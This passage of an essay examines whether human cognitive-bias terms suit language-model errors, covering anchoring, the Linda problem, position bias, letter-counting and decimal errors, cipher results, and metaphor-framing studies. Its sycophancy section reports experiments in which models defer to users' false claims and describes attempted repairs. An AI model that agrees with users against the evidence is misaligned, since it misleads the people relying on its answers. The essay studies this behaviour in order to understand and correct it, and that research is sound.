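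*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) compared anchoring in behaviour with the anchor's measured contribution to the output. It tested six small, mostly older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, on questions like the one about African countries. For each question, it calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. Higher anchors usually raised the average answer. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, though the questions differed.

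The study then divided each prompt into four parts, one of which was the anchor. It measured how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of each answer, averaged over the eight ways of including or leaving out the other parts. The anchor's contribution didn't always rise when the answers did. In GPT-Neo-125M, a high anchor often raised the average answer while contributing less than the low anchor did.

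That mismatch is limited evidence because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers. An anchor that made high answers more likely and low ones less likely could leave the average unchanged. Valencia-Clavijo says that the method doesn't identify an internal mechanism, and that anchoring-like behaviour doesn't imply the same process as in people.

### Repairs borrowed from psychology

If models and people anchor for the same reason, remedies that work on people should also work on models. Huang and colleagues tried several fixes on two models, with mixed results. The table shows the share of questions on which the models anchored.

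| Repair | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Prompt to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Request to rethink the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Prompt based on dual-process theory | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The careful-thinking prompt probably had no real effect on either model, since a difference of two or three points on about 100 questions is only two or three questions. The background knowledge was meant to help without giving the answer away. For example, a question about plastic waste from British homes came with the number of households in the country. The researchers don't explain why the background knowledge made Llama so much worse, but the extra figures may have acted as further anchors.

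The dual-process prompt told the model to work out its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and to ask how it would judge without one. The model wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning and then answered again. On the two-step questions, anchoring fell from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. On questions with irrelevant numbers, it rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen, which cancelled out the improvement in Qwen's overall rate.

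Defenders of human terms can point out that a prompt based on a theory of human thinking produced the largest improvement in the table. Critics can reply that it made one kind of anchoring worse, and that telling a model to think carefully, the remedy one would try first on a person, did nothing useful. (Huang and colleagues also note that their reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, but Kraishan's more direct comparison found no such benefit.)

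The successful prompt may not owe much to dual-process theory. If the problem were an unchecked fast process, the request to rethink should have helped too. The successful prompt differed in directing the model away from the anchor and towards other grounds for an answer. Selective accessibility implies that doing this should reduce anchoring in people, and Huang and colleagues cite work by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson suggesting that it can. This is a small piece of evidence that people and models respond alike to the same manipulation. But an engineer who thought of the anchor simply as misleading text might have written much the same prompt.

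### The Linda problem

In the anchoring experiments, the researchers avoided questions that the models' training data was likely to cover. But training data almost certainly includes discussions of the most famous test of the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller.

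A model might be doing something similar when it answers wrongly, or it might answer correctly only because it memorised the answer. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, investigated this by changing words that don't affect the logic. They wrote hundreds of new problems of the same kind and gave models two versions of each.

One experiment replaced the tempting detail with an irrelevant one. In the tempting version, Kai, a community leader who wants to preserve his cultural heritage, was a law enforcement worker who "participates in cultural preservation organizations". In the other, he was one who "learns to play the ukulele". With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o got only the version with the irrelevant detail right in 360 of 400 pairs, and only the tempting version right in 5.

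Jiang and colleagues count this as evidence against genuine reasoning, because a genuine reasoner would ignore the detail. Most people wouldn't be genuine reasoners by that standard either. Judgement by resemblance predicts this result, since ukulele lessons don't fit Kai's description. The experiment shows that these models weren't reliably applying the rule of probability, but it also makes them look more like people.

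The results of another experiment are harder to explain in human terms. The researchers put a solved example before each of 500 problems. The example was the original Linda problem in one version, and in the other Linda was renamed Bob. The table shows how many problems a model solved after only one of the two examples.

| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 110 | 13 |
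| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 64 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 |

For most models the two columns are far apart, though they should be about equal if the name made no difference. This is presumably because the models had learned to associate "Linda" with the many texts that explain the fallacy. Jiang and colleagues didn't test people, but a person who had just read a solution would be unlikely to forget it just because its subject was called Bob.

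So wrong answers that resemble people's may have a human-like cause, while the right answers depend on a famous name. These models date from 2024, but the problem of familiar wording has persisted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered the Linda problem so that the description states that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement", and the second is certain. A model that had learned only the usual answer would choose the first. The paper presents an answer from OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium". *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that reasoning generally made models more robust on counterintuitive probability problems, but that some correct answers may still have depended on familiar wording.

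Testing models on new problems rules out the possibility that they memorised the questions. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used a formal theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems, each with a predicted human error, and gave them to 38 models. In models that users rated more highly, a larger share of the errors matched the predictions. This is good evidence that capable models can err in human ways without memorisation. The paper draws no conclusion about mechanisms, and describes the overlap as holding "irrespective of any underlying cognitive mechanisms".

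Models might also learn a bias from accounts of people having it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of what other people had done, in cases where the behaviour clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The models still leaned towards the reported behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling for language models. A bias learned this way would come from people but have a different cause in the model, since people commit the conjunction fallacy without having read about it. The persona account of model errors requires only that the model learned the bias from people, not that it produces the bias the way people do.

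### Order effects

People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Similarly, language models often find information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long prompt, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". Researchers have identified a possible cause of the models' weakness that has nothing to do with psychology.

Most language models compute each token's meaning by combining information from tokens in the text, in proportions that the model calculates. A rule called the causal mask limits these to the token itself and earlier ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this rule favours the beginning of a text, and that the advantage grows with every layer.

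Three tokens are enough to see why. Suppose that each token draws equally on every token it can see. The first sees only itself, the second takes half from the first, and the third takes a third from each. After one layer, then, a third of the third token's information comes from the first. In the next layer it again takes a third from each, but the second and third tokens now contain information from the first. The first token's share becomes

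1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

or about 61%. After another layer it is about 79%. In Wu and colleagues' simplified model, the share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the words mean. Real models don't go that far, partly because they have extra connections that carry each token's own information forward.

The researchers also trained small networks to match items with labels. The data were random numbers, with no language, and the right answer was equally likely to be in any position. The networks still did better when the answer came first, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. Human habits of memory or writing could not have caused this effect.

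The full human pattern, an advantage at both ends, appeared only when the training data favoured both ends and the network also had a separate signal for each token's position. Wu and colleagues wonder whether ordinary language also favours both ends. People attend best to beginnings and endings, so writers may have learned to put important information there, and models may have picked up the pattern from their text. If so, human memory would be an indirect cause of the bias in models, although human memory and models work differently.

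A test from psychology could help show whether people and language models favor the first and last items on a list for the same reason. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz found that a short distracting task before recall removed people's advantage in remembering the last items but not the first, which suggested that two kinds of memory were involved. Researchers could put irrelevant text between a list and the question about it, and see whether a model also loses its advantage on the last items.

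The repairs that researchers have tried for position bias don't depend on whether it has the same cause in models and people. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) traced much of the bias to parts of the model's internal activity that track position, and proposed rescaling one of them. *Anchored Answers* (2025) found that small internal changes to GPT-2 models reduced their bias towards certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions and also raised accuracy. The anchor in that title is a position in a list of options, whereas psychologists use the term for a number that someone has just considered. A developer who took "anchored" in the psychologists' sense might tell the model to set aside its first estimate, when the problem is how the model handles position.

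## Model errors that have no human counterpart

Surveys that start from a list of human biases are likely to miss errors that people rarely make. The best-known examples are miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", judging 9.11 larger than 9.9, giving bizarre answers to altered riddles, and denying that 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues discuss all four as apparent problems for their view that an assistant is a human-like character simulated by the network.

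### Miscounted letters

Tokenization, the usual explanation for miscounting letters such as the Ds in DEEPSEEK, can't be the whole explanation. Models receive tokens instead of letters, but they can usually spell those tokens. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words, each a single token.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined the internals of twelve small open models to find where letter counting fails. They asked the models how many times a letter appears in a word, and the correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and most of the post-trained models did only slightly better. Base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1".

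The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. At the end of the word, the probes predicted the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. They worked on words absent from their training data, and even when the model's answer was wrong. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count but suppress it in their last layers.

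Both parts of that conclusion may be too strong. The researchers trained the probe on thousands of labelled words, so it may have done the counting itself from internal activity that contains only the spelling. Their main evidence for suppression is that the wrong answer pulls ahead of the right one in the last layers. But they measured this only in cases where the model answered wrongly, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. The late change may only show when the model settles on an answer. Activation patching gave some independent support for suppression by identifying a component in Qwen's final layer that worked against the right answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also traces a counting failure to the way a model routes information internally.

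Leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), but in November 2025 slight variations still produced errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini answered incorrectly when the question included an extra R in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. These examples came from a few deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, which would correct the answer to that question but leave the underlying fault in place.

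### Comparing decimals

Tokenization may also explain why models have judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 9.11 often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and argues that the model compares the last tokens. Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models also represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. That alone wouldn't cause this error, because comparing the digits from left to right gives the correct answer, so the model must also be treating 11 as a whole number.

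Children learning decimals also misjudge 9.11 as larger than 9.9, so this error has a human counterpart, though not among adults who can do advanced maths. In some texts, such as lists of software versions, 9.11 does come after 9.9. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) describes the general difficulty that a model must treat the same digits sometimes as a number and sometimes as a string of characters.

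The error can also depend on the layout of the question. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer layout and 95% of the time in its normal chat format, but never in a plainer layout. Sandoval ran each version 1,000 times but had the model always pick its most probable token, so the runs are nearly repeats of one observation. The model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both the plainer and the question-and-answer layouts. If it only compared the last tokens, it should have got that pair wrong too, because 12 is larger than 7.

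Models have more trouble when two numbers are in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven small open models were right 50% to 70% of the time, and two of them almost always chose the second number. GPT-4.1, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine, was right 94% of the time. Probes of the small models' internal activity identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that a probe shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it.

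### Altered riddles and a false "No"

Models answered the altered surgeon riddle as if nobody had changed it, and they can make a similar error in mathematics. Fibonacci's puzzle asks how many rabbits there will be if each pair keeps breeding. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model that answers without written reasoning correctly said that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and returned to the usual solution. Longer reasoning, the obvious fix for a "System 1" error, could therefore make this kind of error more likely.

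*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests whether people do the same by giving them the same altered riddles, using 30 matched pairs of originals and altered versions. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Someone who knows the original might still look for one.

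The arithmetic example is harder to imagine in a person. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its written reasoning. It then began its answer with "No", called the sum incorrect, and immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the model has a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, perhaps because it treats them as trick questions. They compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions. Part of the explanation is that a model can't change text it has already produced, so after writing "No", it could only continue from there.

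Of these four errors, miscounting and the false "No" are the best documented in models current in late 2025. The experiments on decimals mostly used older or smaller models. None of this work covers the models released in the second half of 2026.

### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy and colleagues propose predicting a model's errors from what its training required it to do, instead of from human errors. They compare this to a method in biology. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that stores thousands of seeds in the ground and depends on them much more than the scrub jay does. One would therefore expect it to remember locations better than the jay, and experiments show that it does.

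McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because models learn mainly by predicting internet text. For the same reason, they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even if a simple rule determines the answer.

Bayes' rule explains the second prediction. Finding the best output for a given input is equivalent to maximising

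P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is the probability of the output as a piece of text. If a model applied a rule perfectly, only one output would fit the input, and its probability as text wouldn't matter. But suppose a model has learned a cipher imperfectly. It gives the first factor a value of 0.9 for the right decoding and 0.01 for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more probable as text. The wrong decoding then wins by about 11 to 1. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate the two factors separately.)

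"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. With a shift of 13, it was right 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of unlikely words. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", written with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

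Other tasks showed the same pattern. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two versions of each.

| Task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Form a word from a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Calculate a formula | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |

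The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common online, while the second has no special use. The last row is a check on this explanation. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but mentions of ascending and descending order differed by a factor of only about 1.5. As predicted, GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both orders.

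People probably show some of these effects too. Most people would find reverse alphabetical order harder than alphabetical order, and would decode a sensible sentence more easily than a jumble. The cipher result is much stranger. Anyone who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two, so a researcher working from a list of human biases would not have thought to compare these shifts.

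In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better on rare tasks than earlier models had. It formed words from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, and it used more on some rare tasks than on their common versions even when its accuracy was the same. When every word in a list began with "i", which made sorting harder, it again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

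Training for reasoning had therefore reduced the influence of probability but not removed it. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. McCoy and colleagues suggest having models run code for such tasks, because code applies a rule the same way however improbable the answer is.

### Could any error refute the persona account?

Marks and colleagues reply that the network tries to portray a competent assistant but sometimes lacks the ability. They imagine a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right figure, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the last explanation would count against their account, and they think the first two explain typical model mistakes much better. For instance, they suggest that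 a model miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" because the network itself doesn't know the number.

The probe results make that example less certain, at least for small models, but they don't refute the reply. A network that encodes a word's spelling but can't use it to count letters still lacks the ability to answer. Sandoval's result is a bigger problem for the reply, because the same network compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in a plain layout but usually failed in the chat format, where it plays the assistant. A defender could say that the chat format interferes with the network's ability, or that the network is portraying an assistant who is bad at decimals. Either might be true, but an account that allows both explanations can fit almost any wrong answer.

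A wrong answer alone therefore can't refute it. Researchers would have to show that the network could have answered correctly in the same setting, and that the error served a purpose that made no sense for the character, like the coded message in the story. Letter-counting errors don't appear to serve such a purpose.

Marks and colleagues partly accept that this reply weakens their account. They say the account predicts human-like intentions but not always human-like behaviour, because the network may be unable to carry out those intentions. The account therefore predicts little about which strange errors to expect. The frequency of the two ciphers explains why GPT-4 should manage a shift of 3 and fail at a shift of 2, but "limited ability" does not.

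### Missing ability or incidental obstacle?

A model that fails at something a child could do may still have the underlying ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against two ways of judging models too quickly by human standards.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental may have caused it. For example, the test may also require a different skill. To test grammar, researchers can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Millière and Rathkopf cite Hu and Frank, who found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. A model that does badly only when asked directly may be sensitive to grammar but poor at answering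 questions about it.

A model may also make errors because it has too little computation available. An experimental model called Huginn was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps it favoured "jars" for the gap, but after more steps it favoured "glow sticks". In other cases, one process inside a model interferes with another. Small networks trained on a type of addition had already learned a general method, but answers they had memorised kept causing errors until further training removed those answers.

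The second mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can add if it has a general method, however unfamiliar, that works on new numbers, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. By the same reasoning, representing numbers digit by digit isn't a defect in itself.

Their first warning could be used to excuse any failure, as could the persona account's appeal to limited ability. To guard against this, researchers can remove the supposed obstacle without revealing the answer and check whether the same model then succeeds. Llama succeeded on 9.8 and 9.11 when only the layout was changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8 before denying it, so it evidently could do the arithmetic. More arithmetic training would be a poor first fix for either error.

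The cipher results are less clear. McCoy and colleagues mostly used simple prompts, and they state that a low score doesn't show that a model can't do a task. The success of o1-preview doesn't show whether GPT-4 had the ability either, because the two models were trained differently.

Retraining results are similarly hard to interpret. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on comparisons between notations, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when they added a training objective that made it easier for a probe to identify the larger number. The training may have helped the models use information they already had, or taught them to compare the numbers properly for the first time.

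The decisive experiment on letter counting in small models would be to block the components that seem to suppress the right count and see whether the models then answer correctly. Datta and colleagues haven't yet tested any repairs.

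## Whether terminology changes what researchers try

Critics of borrowed terms need evidence that the words change which causes researchers look for or which repairs they try. So far, their best measurements are only of how common human-like language is in research papers.

### Counting human-like sentences

Ibrahim and Cheng adapted a measure called AnthroScore. It removes the name of the system from a sentence and has RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, estimate how well each pronoun would fit in its place:

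A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

Suppose that in "___ struggles to understand the question", RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" 3%. The ratio is 2, so A is above zero and the sentence counts as human-like. An abstract counts as human-like if it has at least one such sentence.

Ibrahim and Cheng applied this to 158,847 computer science papers that mention a system, network or model. The share of abstracts describing these in human-like terms rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language technology, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022, and was highest in work on interpretability, ethics and dialogue.

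These figures show that the language is widespread, but not that it has misled anyone. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "hallucinate" and "understand", but also "train", "prompt" and "achieve". A researcher who writes about prompting a model has made no assumption about its mind. Abstracts with more sentences about a system are also more likely to be counted. If each such sentence had a 6% chance of scoring as human-like, an abstract with seven would have a 35% chance of being counted, and one with eight would have a 39% chance. One more such sentence per abstract could therefore produce most of the recent rise.

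The bigger limitation is that the measure covers only wording. To detect harm, someone would have to compare high-scoring and low-scoring papers about the same error and check whether their authors tested different causes.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have directly tested whether a metaphor changes the solutions people choose. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics.

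The researchers had first asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. They wanted to hunt down the beast, but to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread. Readers of the crime report differed in a similar way. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Two people classified the answers without knowing which version each reader had seen. Only 3% of readers named the metaphor when asked what had influenced them most.

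In one follow-up experiment, which is close to what critics fear in AI research, readers chose one of four topics to investigate before recommending anything. After reading the beast version, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% after the virus version. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, and when readers gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The word seems to have mattered only when it gave people a way to interpret what they read next.

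In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's second set of experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, people picked from a list of policies, and the metaphor influenced even those who couldn't remember it. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect. They added a neutral version of the report that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the report. Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word they saw. The first three experiments had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth used 1,026 people. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the average preference was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

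Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies was in the wrong category. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as leaning towards enforcement (59 on a scale from 0 to 100), but by 2014 they rated them closer to social reform (37). The new ratings were a good reason to reclassify the policy. With it reclassified, readers of the beast version in the fourth experiment chose enforcement about 5 percentage points more often than readers of the virus version. But when Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined these data with a new experiment of their own, the old classification reversed the metaphor's apparent effect, so the result depends heavily on how one policy is classified.

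In another experiment, they avoided the problem by offering only two choices, street patrols or better education. After "beast", 61.0% of people chose patrols, compared with 53.4% after "virus". That difference is less than half the original and only just statistically significant.

The wider literature also points to small effects. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. It measured each effect as the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread of answers within a group. Metaphorical words had an average effect of 0.04, which would put the average reader of a metaphor at about the 52nd percentile of people who read plain text. Metaphorical concepts, such as reporting an election as a game in any wording, had an average effect of 0.22,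 or about the 59th percentile. Experiments published in journals found larger effects than the rest (0.13 against 0.05), so these averages may be somewhat too high.

This fits Ibrahim and Cheng's view that the assumptions behind a term matter more than the term. If the same holds in AI research, replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" in a paper that still treats the model as a patient would change little. However, the 16 experiments that measured beliefs rather than attitudes give the critics some support. Metaphorical words had an effect of 0.27 in those experiments, though with a wide margin of error. A diagnosis is a belief about a cause, so this may be the more relevant figure.

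### Tests with descriptions of AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of human-like language on 815 adults in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer wording. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and similar topics.

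The wording had no substantial effect. Another group's views shifted considerably after it read articles about the dangers of AI, so the questions could detect a change of opinion. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) examined whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more, and Hou and colleagues report that it also found no overall effect.

Neither experiment asked anyone to explain or repair an error, and neither tested people who build models. No published experiment seems to do both. It is hard to guess how engineers would differ from the public. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors influence people only when people need them to understand the subject. Engineers know more about language models than most readers do, so metaphors should influence them less, but an engineer facing an unexplained error may need a metaphor as much as anyone.

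### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with its user, is a useful case because researchers have recently tested what the word implies. A sycophant flatters others to win their favour, so the word suggests that the model wants approval, and that a developer should either strengthen its character, perhaps by telling it to be independent, or stop rewarding it for flattery.

The second idea has some support. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, cite findings that both people and reward models rate answers higher when they affirm the user, so training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. But they describe the resulting behaviour as a form of updating on new information in the prompt, which models often have to do. In their view, a model that accepts a user's false belief is giving the user's claim more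 weight than the evidence for it deserves.

To test this, they took multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. Sometimes the claim came from the user and sometimes from another source. The models accepted it more often from the user than from a neutral third party, but much more often still from an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. (Gemma's overreaction to advice from a second, fictitious model, described earlier, also involved no user to please.)

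Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would read the answer or that only a private grader would. A person who flatters to win favour should do so less when the other person can't hear, but the models deferred to the user about equally in both conditions.

This is good evidence that the model was not deliberately seeking approval. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because a habit learned from approving ratings might persist when nobody is there to approve. The instructions in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any attempt to please.

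The new description led the researchers to check for a side effect that the word "sycophancy" gives little reason to expect. If deferring to users is part of a useful ability, suppressing it may damage that ability. They compared how often models adopted suggestions from users and from credible sources, on questions where half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a model's mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

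Prompts that warned models against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept what credible sources said. Across the models and repairs, the drop in agreement with users was closely correlated with the drop in acceptance of credible sources (0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for two small open ones). A developer who measured only agreement with users would have counted these prompts as a success.

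To see whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy in the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the error measure ℓ on 512 sycophantic answers:

change in ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make those answers less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered for ordinary questions and, of the billions in the model, set only the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools.

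The researchers repeated the search using only examples in which a model followed a credible source. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and following a credible source only partly share a mechanism. A repair that reduces deference to users without making the model stubborn may therefore be possible, but Shapira and colleagues haven't found one. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or excessive support for a user's moral views. Like "hallucination", "sycophancy" may cover several faults that need different repairs.

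Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky (2026) offer another alternative to the character word. They explain models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs through pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Their account centers on accommodation and epistemic vigilance. Accommodation means going along with what a speaker takes for granted, as people do when they answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark. Epistemic vigilance means checking whether a claim and its source deserve belief. A developer who thought in these terms might check whether the user had asserted the false belief or merely assumed it, a distinction that an instruction to be independent does not address. Ibrahim and Cheng report that repairs based on such linguistic factors make it possible to treat sycophancy together with other model failures.

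Cheng is an author of all three papers, so at least one researcher has criticised the character word and then run experiments based on other descriptions. This is some evidence that a new description can change what people try. But the old word was useful too. Shapira and colleagues compare their private-grader test to how sycophantic people act differently around those whose approval they seek, so taking the human comparison seriously helped show where it fails.

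### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would be to give engineers identical records of a model's errors under different labels. Each record would contain the prompts, the answers from repeated runs and the model's settings. One group would see the error called a hallucination, a second would see a plain description such as "unsupported date", and a third would see only a code, as McDermott suggested. If the first group did worse than the second but no worse than the third, the problem with the human word would be that it is vague, not that it misleads engineers about the cause.

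The researchers would have to know the right diagnosis in advance. They could create the errors themselves, for example by leaving a fact out of a small model's training data, rewarding guesses, or adding a stray line to the prompt. They should also ask other engineers beforehand which repair each label suggests, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did when they asked people how to deal with real beasts and viruses. Otherwise almost any difference between the groups could look like support for the critics.

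Participants would name the likely causes, choose their first three experiments and then propose a repair. The researchers would remove the labels from the answers, then have judges who didn't know the labels score them. The main measure would be whether any of the three experiments could reveal the true cause. The researchers could also test the proposed repairs. Another group should receive a record with an explicit but wrong diagnosis. If even that didn't sway the participants, the lack of an effect from a label would be weak evidence that labels have no influence.

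The number of participants needed depends on the expected effect size. Each group would need about 106 engineers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the first crime experiment (74% against 56%), and about 660 for the difference in the last one (61.0% against 53.4%). Giving each engineer several records would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of records, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

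Engineers who have said "hallucination" for years will recognise one whatever the record calls it, so some of the errors should have no common name. One example is the model wrongly answering "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. One group could see this error labelled "contrarianism" and another could see it labelled "error type 4". The researchers could then count how many people in each group tried telling the model to be more agreeable before checking whether it answers "No" to other simple sums.
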